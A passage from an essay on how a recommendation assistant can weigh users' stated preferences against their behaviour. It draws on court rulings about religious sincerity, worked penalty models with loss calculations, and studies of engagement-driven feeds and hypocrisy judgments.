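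| Weight on reading | Share of the variation in observed reading that is natural | Typical error in the assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 points |
| 0.59 | 74% | 5.4 points |
| 0.68 | 68% | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 50% | 10 points |

With a weight of 1, the assistant does no better than if it ignored reading and gave everyone the same estimate. Most of the improvement comes from lowering the weight from 1 to 0.68, and lowering it further to the best weight, 0.59, adds only a little. The calculation considers only accuracy and leaves out the time people waste opening articles they will not read. Including that time would favor an even lower weight.

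This defense should last longer than secrecy or old records, because the calculation already assumes that people know the weight and respond to it. But it depends on the designers keeping the weight at 0.59, even when the less distorted data that results seems to justify 0.74. If they raise it, people will game their reading more, and after further updates the weight will drift back to 0.68. Competition can make the commitment harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals.

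## How do courts judge sincerity when people fall short of what they profess?

American judges have dealt with gaps between what people profess and what they do for decades, because the law sometimes excuses people from a rule that conflicts with their religion. Someone whose faith forbids fighting may avoid the draft, and a prisoner whose faith forbids pork may get different meals. People can therefore gain by professing a belief, and many who profess one do not live up to it.

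Courts may decide whether someone sincerely holds a religious belief, but not whether the belief is true. The Supreme Court drew this line in *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a fraud case against leaders of a religious movement who had collected $3 million from their followers. Brady's *Religious Sincerity and Imperfection* explains that the jury could not decide whether Guy Ballard was a divine messenger, but it could decide whether the defendants believed he was. In effect, judges look for strategic misreports and leave honest mistakes alone.

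### Two employees of the New York Fed

In 2021, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York required its staff to be vaccinated against Covid unless they had a medical or religious exemption. Two executive assistants, Jeanette Diaz and Lori Gardner-Alfred, asked for religious exemptions. The bank refused and later fired them, and they sued. A district judge ruled against both without a trial, which a judge may do only if no reasonable jury could side with the plaintiff. In *Gardner-Alfred v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the ruling against Gardner-Alfred but not the one against Diaz.

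Diaz, a Catholic, said her faith forbade vaccines produced with cell lines from aborted fetuses. The bank had plenty of evidence against her sincerity. She had taken medicines without checking whether they were made that way. She subscribed to at least eight newsletters that opposed the vaccines on secular grounds. She had also requested a medical exemption but dropped the request because her doctor disagreed. When her pastor refused to sign a template letter from the Colorado Catholic Conference, she signed it herself and submitted it.

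The appeals court thought a jury could interpret these facts either way. Diaz said she could take a medicine as long as she did not know it was made with fetal cells, but she believed the Covid vaccines were. Her secular worries might have been her real reason, or she might have had both secular and religious objections. Going against her pastor could even be a sign of conviction, and the court pointed out that Martin Luther was sincere although his church considered him a heretic. It called her inconsistent conduct "at best, impeachment evidence", which a jury could use to doubt her word but a judge could not treat as settling the question.

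Gardner-Alfred said she had belonged for 20 years to the Temple of the Healing Spirit, which opposes invasive Western medicine. Over the previous decade she had taken prescription drugs, received injections and implants, and had two operations. She admitted that some of this was against her beliefs. She had also taken a Covid test, saying she "just felt at that moment it wasn't invasive". A simple cross-check of her conduct against her stated beliefs would probably have made her look worse than Diaz. But the court said her inconsistency was not enough to decide her case either.

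Gardner-Alfred's claim failed because of what she said about belonging to the Temple. She could not name anyone she had attended a service with, or say whether she had been to more than five online services in five years. She testified first that nobody had ever sent her a link to a service, then that links had come by email, but she never produced any of those emails. Her only documents were an affidavit and a letter from the Temple's founder calling her "a member in excellent standing". An investigator for the bank with no connection to the Temple bought the same package for $487, and his letter called him the same thing. Gardner-Alfred first said she had paid through an app, but when she could not produce a record, she said she had handed $487 in cash to a stranger on a street in Brooklyn.

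The investigator's purchase showed that Gardner-Alfred's letter was worthless as evidence of membership, since a stranger could get one as easily as a member could. It did not prove that she wasn't a member, but it left only her own testimony, which the court found too contradictory and incomplete for any reasonable jury to believe. Diaz had also used someone else's letter, but hers set out a belief she said she shared, not facts about her. Using a template is not dishonest in itself, since many people struggle to put their beliefs into words.

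The Second Circuit amended its opinion in August, changing its discussion of whether the vaccines conflicted with Diaz's beliefs but not its reasoning about sincerity. An expert had testified that manufacturers do not use fetal cells to make the mRNA vaccines, though other evidence showed that researchers had used fetal cell lines in testing them. In July, the court had said it mattered whether Diaz believed that fetal cells were used in developing the vaccines. The August version puts more weight on how the vaccines were actually produced, but under it, Diaz's own faith still determines what counts as "produced with" fetal cells.

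The court sent Diaz's claims back to the district court for trial, according to JURIST's *US federal court opens door for employees' 'religious accommodation' vaccination suit*. It did not find that she was sincere, and a jury could still disbelieve her. Other claimants have lost at trial. In *UMass Hospital Co. Beats Ex-VP's COVID Vaccine Firing Claim*, Muyskens (2026) reported that a jury in September found a hospital compliance officer who refused a Covid shot had failed to show a sincere religious belief against vaccination.

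### Why a lapse is not proof

In *Reed v. Faulkner* (1988), a prisoner had eaten meat and shaved his beard, both against his stated beliefs. The appeals court held that these lapses were relevant to his sincerity but not conclusive. Judge Richard Posner observed that some religions make unrealistic demands on their followers. He also thought lapses mattered more in prison than elsewhere, because an inmate may take up a religion just to harass the staff.

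The Second Circuit quoted two later cases that take the same view. In *Moussazadeh v. Texas Department of Criminal Justice* (2012), the court said that "even the most sincere practitioner may stray from time to time". Under *Grayson v. Schuler* (2012), believers do not forfeit their religious rights merely because they are not scrupulous in their observance. By Bayes' rule, a lapse is only weak evidence of insincerity if many sincere believers lapse.

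Courts also allow for people who have changed or are still working out what they believe. Paula Hobbie had worked at a jewelry store for more than two years when she became a Seventh-day Adventist, refused to work on Saturdays and lost her job. The Supreme Court held that the timing of her conversion did not matter. In an earlier case, the steelworker Eddie Thomas quit rather than make parts for tanks, although he had probably made steel for weapons before. The Court ruled for him even though he was "struggling" with his beliefs. A learner that relied on old records would probably have flagged both.

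### Prisoners who break religious diets

In 2011, Brady described a split among courts over whether a prison places a "substantial burden" on a prisoner's religion by withdrawing a religious diet when the prisoner breaks it. Federal law forbids such a burden unless the prison has a compelling reason.

James Daly, a Jewish prisoner, temporarily lost his kosher meals after guards reported him for eating other food three times. The appeals court found no substantial burden, because he had eaten the other food only after turning down the kosher meals. Another appeals court had also ruled against Keith Brown-El, a Muslim prisoner who lost his special Ramadan meals after eating one meal in the daytime.

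A third court disagreed in the case of Leroy Lovelace, whom a guard had wrongly accused of breaking the Ramadan fast. The prison removed him from the fasting program and barred him from group prayers. The court held that this was a substantial burden, and that it would have been one even if he had broken the fast. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson dissented because he thought the prison could limit the program to people who kept the fast, since practice was the most reliable indicator of sincerity. The prison eventually won when a lower court found it had a compelling reason for its policy.

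Brady argues that neither side asked whether the prisoner was sincere. If he was insincere, the prison has not burdened any religious practice. If he was sincere, taking away the diet prevents him from keeping it and leaves him no chance to repent and do better. The same would happen to Mara if the assistant stopped offering her long articles because she had opened too many clips.

Brady would have courts presume that a prisoner is sincere and let the prison try to prove otherwise. A lapse would be weak evidence of insincerity. It would be much more suspicious if a prisoner asked for kosher food one month, Ramadan meals the next and then kosher food again, or showed no interest in Judaism until kosher meals became available.

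Brady's presumption depends partly on how little most prisoners gain by pretending. In one state, every kosher meal consisted of a fruit, a vegetable, a granola bar and a liquid supplement. Prison staff can also see who prays, attends services and asks for religious books. The presumption would be harder to defend if kosher food were better than the ordinary food, or if nobody could observe the prisoners.

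### Mixed motives

Having a secular reason to want an exemption does not make a religious reason insincere. In *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, Chapman (2017) imagines that the owners of Hobby Lobby, a company that objected to paying for some contraceptives, also wanted publicity and disliked President Obama. Those motives might give them a reason to lie about their religion, but would not defeat their claim if the religious objection was sincere. Chapman adds that most people cannot separate what they believe because of their religion from what they have absorbed from the people around them.

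A learner can't simply copy this rule. An exemption is usually all or nothing, so one sincere religious objection can be enough to justify it. But Mara reports a number. If she sincerely wants 65% long articles but adds 15 points to impress her housemates, her sincerity about the 65% does not justify the extra 15 points.

### Timing, detail and history

In cases about conscientious objectors to military service, courts have also looked at whether a person's statements are consistent. Philip Witmer first asked his draft board to exempt him as a farmer, promising to increase production for the war effort, and also said he was a conscientious objector. When the board refused, he asked for an exemption as a minister. He later said that a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the boy who throws them, which is hard to reconcile with his offer to help the war effort. The Supreme Court upheld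 the refusal in 1955.

Chapman considers the case close, but thinks the board was right to ask Witmer how his statements fitted together. In Chapman's view, courts should consider whether a belief makes sense as part of someone's religious life story, which may include conversions and failures and need not be perfectly consistent.

The timing of a claim can raise suspicion without settling whether the claim is sincere. Irwin Messinger claimed conscientious objector status two years after registering for the draft, and only after several attempts to get a student exemption had failed. A court counted the delay against him. Mary Hanna went through medical school on an army scholarship and asked for an exemption shortly before she was due to report for duty. A court still upheld her claim, because it saw no contradiction in her explanation that she had been uncertain about her religious beliefs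 when she accepted the scholarship.

Gardner-Alfred had a bigger problem because she could provide so little detail about her 20 years of membership. But detail is an imperfect test too. Honest people can have poor memories or describe their beliefs badly, and anyone can now ask a chatbot to write a thorough and moving statement of faith. Details are more useful when someone can check them, as the bank did when it asked for the emails containing links to services.

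### A hospital's list of 30 medicines

Conway Regional, a hospital system in Arkansas, tried to test employees' sincerity by asking them to be consistent. It had required flu shots for several years and received two or three requests for religious exemptions each year. When it required Covid shots in 2021, it received about 45 requests from almost 1,800 employees, many citing the use of fetal cell lines. In Becker's Hospital Review's *An Arkansas healthcare CEO's 'excruciating decision' amid vaccination exemption controversy*, chief executive Matt Troup said the hospital could tell from this that "something else was going on".

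The hospital then asked these employees to sign a form affirming that they did not use, and never would use, any of 30 common medicines, including Tylenol, Sudafed and Benadryl, or any other medicine developed or tested with fetal cell lines. According to *Prove it, hospital asks unvaccinated employees claiming religious exemption* in Becker's Hospital Review, Troup wanted to confirm that employees were sincere and to inform those who did not know how widely researchers use such cells.

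The surge in requests suggested that most of the new objectors were reacting to something about the Covid vaccine, but it did not suggest that they were lying. It was also not a clean test of whether people change what they report when their reports have more influence, because an exemption had already excused people from a required shot when the hospital mandated only flu vaccination. The vaccine and public attention to fetal cells had both changed. Someone who objected to those cells might have had no reason to refuse a flu shot.

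The form could not reliably separate sincere employees from the rest either. An employee who had invented an objection could sign the form and keep taking Tylenol at home. A sincere employee might have refused to sign because she thought testing a medicine on fetal cells was less serious than making it with them, or because she doubted she could keep such a sweeping promise for life. Carefully honest people may therefore have been less willing to sign than liars. The form also required more consistency than courts do.

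Employees who had read the list could no longer say, as Diaz did, that they did not know about those medicines. If they kept taking them, they would have more to explain, but the hospital had no obvious way to find out whether they were still taking them.

Only a handful of employees signed at first. The hospital gave provisional exemptions to those who did not sign and said it might ask them again later. Troup concluded that many of the staff were really worried about the vaccine itself. He may have been right, but employees can have both that worry and a religious objection.

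Exempt employees also had to accept regular Covid testing and possible reassignment. Those conditions may have discouraged insincere requests more effectively than the form did, since people who only mildly disliked the vaccine might have preferred a shot to months of testing. Chapman notes that American law has often used alternative service to make exemptions less attractive to insincere objectors.

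### Should courts test sincerity at all?

Some critics think courts believe people too easily. The legal scholar Donald Giannella wrote in 1967 that restricting someone's religious freedom does not seriously injure their conscience if they repeatedly act against the religious duties they profess. That is plausible for someone who joins a fast and then ignores all of it, but less so for someone who keeps failing and is ashamed, since repeated failure can also be a sign of weak will. Wilkinson had a more practical worry, that judges would end up managing the smallest details of prison life.

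In 2015 the comedian John Oliver mocked lax rules by founding a church, Our Lady of Perpetual Exemption, which received tens of thousands of dollars within weeks. Oliver said the church was entitled to receive the money tax-free. Chapman argues that it was not, because Oliver was insincere, but worries that people will stop supporting religious freedom if they think it protects frauds.

Other critics do not want courts to judge sincerity at all. In his dissent in the Ballard case, Justice Robert Jackson argued that people cannot judge whether someone believes something without also judging whether it is believable. If he was right, members of unfamiliar religions will seem insincere more often than members of familiar ones.

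Chapman accepts this danger, but would address it by forbidding courts to infer insincerity from how implausible a belief seems. In other respects, courts should treat sincerity like any other question about someone's state of mind. Refusing to test it would also harm other people. If someone avoids the draft with a false claim, for example, another person has to serve instead.

Chapman also warns of "suspicion creep", in which judges who do not rule on sincerity let their doubts about it influence other parts of a decision. In a 1995 marijuana case, the judge declined to examine whether the defendant was sincere, but wrote that he suspected the man knew that calling his beliefs religious might protect him. Such doubts can lead judges to define "religion" or "burden" too narrowly, which hurts sincere people in later cases. Similarly, if designers built a learner not to estimate sincerity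 but still trained it to discount reports that predict behavior badly, it might unintentionally treat weak-willed people as if they were lying.

### How a learner differs from a court

Courts have much better tools for investigating one person than a learner with millions of users does. Gardner-Alfred's story lost credibility under questioning, after the two sides had spent almost a year gathering evidence. The judge also ordered the plaintiffs and their lawyer to pay more than $50,000 for withholding documents. A learner cannot investigate each user this way, and most people would not want it to. Mara's assistant could ask her a few questions, but it would usually have no independent way to check her answers.

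The people courts see are also unusual, because suing an employer takes money and years of effort, which probably discourages many whose objection is weak or invented. Mara, by contrast, can type 80% into a settings page in a second. A learner that overlooks lapses as readily as courts do may therefore be too generous, at least when a false report is easy to make and benefits the person a lot.

The ruling in Diaz's favor was partly about who should decide. The appeals court had to interpret the evidence in her favor because a jury would hear the case later, and that jury could still hold her conduct against her. The assistant has to choose Mara's feed tonight and has no jury to pass the question to. Diaz could also appeal when she lost, but Mara may never find out that the assistant has discounted her report.

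The courts' long experience does not show that they judge sincerity accurately. Chapman knew of no empirical studies of how courts judge religious sincerity. There is usually no way to tell whether a court was right unless the claimant later confesses.

Courts have to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Claimants normally have to show that they are more likely than not sincere. Brady would put the burden on the prison instead, and Kathleen Brady, a different legal scholar, would require clear and unmistakable evidence of insincerity. Chapman defends the ordinary rule because a stricter standard for proving insincerity would let through more false claims.

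A learner needs a rule like this too, even if its designers never write one down. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one in three users with a gap like Mara's is strategic. If the assistant believes everyone who is more likely than not to be sincere, it will believe all the users with this gap, including the third who are strategic. If it requires a 75% chance of sincerity, it will reject all of them, including the two-thirds who are sincere.

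## What is lost when every discrepancy is treated as a lie?

A learner could penalize every gap between what people say and what they do, whatever the cause, instead of estimating how likely each person is to be sincere. The penalty might be a fee, a delay or less weight for the person's future requests. The rule would be easy to explain and would apply equally to everyone. The main argument for it is that it can deter exaggeration.

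Take the feed that Mara shares with her housemates. She wants 50% long articles, which is also what she reads, and she reports 80% to offset their 35%. Write these shares as decimals, and suppose that Mara's loss is

(feed − 0.5)² + p × |report − 0.5|

The first term grows as the feed moves away from what she wants. The second is the penalty, a rate p multiplied by the distance between her report and her behavior. Her best report is then 0.8 − 4.5p, so a rate of about 0.067 lowers it to 50%. Such a low rate is enough because her report counts for only a third of the feed, so she gains little from each point of exaggeration. The feed now contains 40% long articles instead of 50%, which is much closer to what her housemates want.

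Treating every discrepancy as a lie punishes many people who mean what they say but fall short anyway. Fining people for broken promises would be an excellent rule if honest people were never fined, but only someone who is sure to keep a promise has nothing to fear from it.

### What a penalty does to an honest report

Now give Mara a feed of her own that simply follows her report, r. This time she sincerely wants 80% long articles and still reads 50%. Her loss is

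(r − 0.8)² + p × |r − 0.5|

If she lowers her report slightly, she saves p per unit in penalties and loses 2 × (0.8 − r) per unit because the feed gets worse. She stops where the two are equal:

2 × (0.8 − r) = p, so r = 0.8 − p/2

Her report falls as the rate p rises, reaching 0.5 when p is 0.6. It stays at 0.5 at higher rates because a lower report would create a gap in the other direction.

| Penalty rate | Her report | Loss from the feed | Penalty she pays | Total loss |
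|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.0275 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 or more | 50% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

At rates of 0.6 or higher, Mara's report only repeats her behavior. The assistant already has her reading history, so it learns nothing new, and she gets the same feed she would get if it ignored her report. She also incurs no penalty, because her report matches her behavior. Designers who looked at the data might conclude that the rule had made everyone honest.

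Low rates distort her report much less. At a rate of 0.1, she reports 75% instead of the 80% she believes, and designers who knew her loss function could add the five points back. But she is still penalized for a report close to the truth. The penalty accounts for 0.025 of her total loss of 0.0275. Reporting exactly 80% would have raised her loss to 0.03, so she is slightly better off saying something she does not believe.

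Even a low rate p makes small gaps disappear from people's reports. If long articles make up 50% of what someone reads, and they want a share within p/2 of that, they will report 50%. At a rate of 0.2, this covers everyone who wants between 40% and 60%, and at 0.6, everyone who wants between 20% and 80%. Designers cannot recover the gaps by adding points back, because people who want different things have given the same answer.

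The exact threshold depends on assuming that Mara's loss grows with the square of the distance. If her loss were proportional to the distance, she would report honestly at every rate below 1 and report 50% at every rate above it. In both cases, a high enough penalty makes her report useless to the learner.

When the feed is Mara's alone, penalizing discrepancies has no benefit to offset these losses. If she were strategic and wanted 50%, she would already report 50%, since exaggerating would only give her a worse feed. The penalty therefore deters no misreporting and affects her only if she is sincere.

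### How many of the accused are lying?

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 100 misreport strategically and the other 900 are sincere. Its cross-check flags 90% of the strategic users and 50% of the sincere ones. That makes 90 strategic users and 450 sincere ones, so punishing everyone flagged would punish five sincere users for each strategic one.

This is Bayes' rule again, and the result depends on how common strategic users are and how often sincere users have gaps:

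| Strategic users | Sincere users flagged | Flagged users who are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |

The check catches 90% of strategic users in every row. The 82% in the first row is the share of older adults who intended to exercise but did not, so a check that flags half of sincere users is not especially bad.

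As a penalty deters more liars, honest people make up a larger share of those it punishes. If the penalty persuades 80 of the platform's 100 strategic users to stop exaggerating, and the sincere users carry on as before, the check flags 18 of the remaining 20 strategic users and still flags 450 sincere ones. Now only one flagged user in 26 is strategic. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that the penalty is useless, but anyone who treats a flag as proof of lying here will be wrong nearly every time.

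A sincere user also has no good way to respond to the accusation. A strategic user can avoid the penalty by telling the truth, but a sincere user is already doing that and can avoid it only by changing long-standing behavior, faking a change, or giving a false report.

### The information in a gap

Kleinberg and colleagues developed a model in which the gap between what users say they value and what they do gives a platform the information it needs. As in Shirali's model, each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. Here, the deliberate side gets value from a session until it has had enough, and the impulsive side may keep the user scrolling after that. Kleinberg and colleagues call content "moreish" if, like potato chips, it is hard to stop consuming.

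Their model lets a platform improve its figures in two very different ways. Say each item is worth 3 to a user who still wants to be there, and the time it takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. The user then gains 2 from each wanted item and loses 1 on each unwanted one:

| Type of content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
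| Stays interesting for longer | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third types both produce sessions of five items on average, but one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other. A platform that measures only average session length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish (harder to stop consuming), sessions get longer until the user gains nothing from them, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can vary only moreishness, maximizing session length leaves the user with zero net value.

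The platform could tell which situation it is in by asking users how many items they wanted to see. Users in the second row would say five, so there would be no gap. Users in the third would say two, and the gap of three would measure how moreish the content is. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys of this kind. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, but a few answers may be enough to show whether longer sessions are making people better or worse off. If the platform penalized the gap, however, users in the third row might say they had wanted all five items, and the platform would keep showing them moreish content.

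The model assumes that what the deliberate side wants is what the user really wants, so it cannot show that people's reports deserve this trust. It does show what a platform would lose by dismissing those reports if they do deserve it. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against simply minimizing the gap, since someone who has quit the platform entirely has no gap either.

Evidence from real users suggests that stated preferences provide information that engagement doesn't. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see others like it.

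Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm, so inferring their preferences from time spent alone would have suggested that they preferred it.

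These users had little reason to exaggerate, because they were answering a research survey that did not control their feeds. They might still have wanted to seem more civil than they were, but one result counts against that. Milli and colleagues also ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the user's opponents stayed at about the same level. People who were only trying to look civil would probably have rejected that hostility too.

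That result also shows that stated preferences are not necessarily the better guide. Ranking tweets by them might show people fewer opposing views, although Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, which may have included few civil ones from the other side.

The gap also depends heavily on which behavior a learner compares with the report. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition and caring. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified.

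How they engaged with posts may explain this. The values in posts that people reposted matched their own fairly well (correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans), but for posts they replied to, the correlations were −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply to a post because they disagree with it, and X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who used replies to check people's stated values could therefore accuse them of not holding the very values they were defending. The evidence on replies is thin, because replies are rare and Epstein and colleagues had only 961 labeled acts of engagement from 149 people. They also haven't yet tested whether arguing with posts causes the algorithm to show people more of them.

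### Correcting scores for flattering answers

Employers have long faced a similar choice when applicants give flattering answers on personality tests, a habit psychologists call socially desirable responding. One remedy is to add questions that few people can honestly answer in the most flattering way, such as whether they have ever been late. The employer then lowers the scores of applicants who give the flattering answer to too many of these questions.

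The trouble is that some people really are unusually punctual. In this invented example, three applicants take a test of conscientiousness, and the employer deducts one point from anyone whose answers look too good:

| Applicant | True level | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who is as reliable as she says | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Ben, who exaggerates | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
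| Carl, who admits his faults | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The correction rightly moves Ben below Carl. But it removes Ana's genuine point along with Ben's false one, so she drops from joint first to joint last, although she is the most conscientious of the three.

How often this happens depends on how much of a flattering answer is true. *Leveraging deep learning for the detection of socially desirable tendencies* reports that socially desirable responding distorts what tests measure and affects who gets hired, but that some research finds it leaves the correlation between personality scores and later outcomes unchanged. Flattering answers may therefore reflect something real about the applicant, such as the ability that faking well seems to require. That would be a reason not to discount them automatically, though it would not make them accurate.

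Rewording the questions may be better than adjusting the scores. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) say the problem arises when flattering questions interact with people's wish to look good. They had undergraduates rewrite test items in more neutral language. The new items drew less flattering answers and measured largely the same traits about as reliably. Bäckström and Björklund caution that rewording does not fully solve the problem. It does, however, avoid taking points away from people like Ana.

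A learner can make the same mistake with values that the employer makes with conscientiousness. If it discounts every request for serious journalism because such requests sound admirable, it will also discount requests from people who love serious journalism and read it every night.

### Who pays for the penalty

In the penalty model, someone who insists on reporting honestly receives a penalty proportional to the gap between what they value and what they do. The largest penalties therefore go to the people who find it hardest to live as they would like.

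Some people whose actions don't match their stated values lack money or time. A father who says he values theatre but can't afford it would be penalized, while a richer man with the same tastes could avoid the penalty by going to a play. A nurse who wants long articles but reads on her phone in five-minute breaks will mostly open short ones. A cross-check seems likely to flag poorer people more often, and if it does, they will also lose more under a uniform penalty.

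People with weak self-control already fail to do what they wanted, and a penalty for the discrepancy then punishes them for having said they wanted it. The penalty could help some of them follow through, as do the commitment devices that some people choose for themselves. Mara might read more if she knew she would be penalized for each evening of clips. But she could avoid the penalty more easily by saying she values reading less, so it rewards her for giving up the goal that a commitment device would help her keep.

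People who are trying to change have the largest gap between their goals and their behavior at the beginning. Suppose Mara decides to raise her reading of long articles from 50% to 80% and tells the assistant, then improves by five points each month. Her gap starts at 30 points and takes six months to close. A penalty based on that gap is heaviest on the first day, when she could use the most help, and she would have avoided it by never trying to change.

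People who fear being called hypocrites may keep quiet about their ideals. In the two experiments in *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, with 962 participants, people blamed someone more for harming the environment if that person had spoken up for climate protection than if they had said nothing. The difference was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. A frequent flyer who expects to keep flying can therefore protect their reputation by never mentioning the climate. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, point out that society suffers when people stay silent about moral issues. Blame ratings don't measure how many people actually stay silent to avoid such penalties.

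Some critics think accusations of hypocrisy have gone too far. Hallsworth, in *Our Obsession with Hypocrisy Is Making Things Worse*, argues that applying the word to the slightest inconsistency turns it into just another insult and drains the meaning from the principles behind it. Hallsworth would go easier on people who sincerely try and fail, and reserve criticism for harmful double standards, such as politicians breaking the Covid rules they expected everyone else to follow. O’Brien and Whelan, in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, go further and argue that even if political hypocrisy is bad, calling it out is worse. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot* quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that when rivals keep unmasking one another, "the general level of sham rises". Something similar happens in private in the penalty model, where a rule against false reports pushes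 a truthful Mara into making one.

### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, found that people don't punish one another for every mismatch between words and deeds. Their explanation is that someone who condemns bad behavior implies that they don't do it themselves, and a hypocrite gets undeserved credit for this. A learner that punished every mismatch would therefore be stricter than people are with one another.

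The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five online studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 participants read stories about drug use in sport, cheating on an exam, missing a deadline and infidelity. They thought better of a character who condemned the behavior, but only if they did not know how the character had behaved. In the second, condemning a behavior improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that". In the third, which was about illegal music downloads, participants had a lower opinion of a downloader who condemned downloading than of one who falsely denied doing it.

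The fourth study, the most relevant to say-do gaps, introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behavior but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The honest hypocrites' words and deeds conflicted as much as those of any other hypocrite, so that conflict alone cannot explain why people dislike hypocrites. In the fifth study, hypocrites who admitted to a different but equally serious offense got no such benefit, so confessing helped only when it corrected the false impression that they avoided the behavior they condemned.

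By this standard, Mara does nothing wrong if she says, "I want 80% long articles, but most evenings I end up watching clips". A learner that penalized her for the 30-point gap would treat her more harshly than these participants would have treated a hypocrite who admitted it. The comparison is loose, because the characters in the stories condemned other people, while Mara is only describing what she wants.

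Schwartz and Inbar (2023), in *Is it good to feel bad about littering?*, found that people can even think better of someone who disapproves of their own behavior. In their first study, 302 participants read about people who often did minor wrongs such as speeding. If a speeder believed speeding was wrong, participants judged the speeding to be worse but the speeder's character to be better. A second study, with 391 participants, suggested that people take the gap between belief and behavior as a sign of a meta-preference, in that they assume the person would like to stop wanting to do it.

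A learner cannot simply copy this leniency, because participants in both sets of experiments knew from the stories what the characters did and, in Schwartz and Inbar's experiments, what the characters privately believed. The assistant has only Mara's word for what she believes. She also gives up less by admitting a lapse than a hypocrite in one of the stories, who loses the credit for behaving well. Her admission makes her account clearer but doesn't show that it is true, because if the assistant trusted everyone who admitted to watching clips, a strategic Mara could admit it too, keep reporting 80% and lose nothing.

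People are not always rewarded for candor either. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) compared how participants judged speakers who said "It is never okay to lie" and speakers who said "It is sometimes okay to lie". Both groups of speakers then told equivalent lies. Across six studies with 3,545 people, participants often judged the second group more harshly, although its words matched its behavior and few participants held the absolute view themselves. Participants took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after seeing the speaker lie.

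This fits with the results on honest hypocrites if people care mainly about the standard someone holds. An honest hypocrite admits to falling short of a standard but keeps it, whereas someone who says lying is sometimes fine has adopted a lower one. Huppert and colleagues found that people, including US government officials, expect others to judge them harshly for admitting to a flexible standard. So people may have a social reason to state high ideals while a learner's penalty gives them a reason to state low ones. Mara might tell her housemates that she wants 80% and tell the assistant that she wants 50%. The assistant would then record a perfect match between her words and her deeds without learning that she was aiming for 80%.

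### When excusing gaps rewards manipulators

Defenders of penalties can reply that leniency also harms people. If the assistant accepts weak will as an excuse for any gap, a strategic Mara can report 80% every week and take ten points of the shared feed from her housemates. They may start exaggerating in the other direction to protect themselves, and all three people's reports will then be useless. Honest people have an interest in preventing this, even if they sometimes receive a small penalty themselves.

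The shared feed shows when the reply succeeds. With the penalty rate at 0.067, a strategic Mara stops exaggerating. Using the same squared losses for everyone, her housemates gain 0.04 between them and she loses 0.01, so the household is better off by 0.03. If she is sincere, she keeps reporting 80%, because more long articles are worth more to her than the penalty. She then pays 0.02 and nobody gains. The household therefore benefits on average only if the probability that she is strategic is above 40%:

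0.03 × 0.4 = 0.02 × 0.6

The penalty does much more harm than good if one user in ten is strategic, but it is worth having if one in two is. The calculation assumes that Mara cannot get around the rule by opening and closing articles she doesn't read. If she can, the penalty no longer stops her and falls only on people who do not game their records.

The reply is also stronger when few sincere people have gaps. If half of users are strategic and the check flags only 10% of the sincere ones, 90% of the people it flags are strategic. Sincere people are less likely to have a gap when the test is a single easy act than when it is a daily struggle with temptation. Someone who keeps failing to read in the evenings has more of an excuse than someone who asks the assistant for a rare book that other users are waiting for and then never opens it. The person who requested the book may have fallen ill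 or lost interest, but if they never open any book they request, the library has good reason to move them down the list.

The case for penalizing a gap between what people say they value and what they do is weakest when a feed affects only the person who asked for it. Being lenient then harms no one else, even if that person is manipulating the system. But many feeds that look private affect other people, because platforms use one person's reports to decide what to show others. The case for a penalty then depends on how much those reports influence strangers' feeds, which the platform can measure but its users usually can't.

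## What can a learner do instead of punishing discrepancies?

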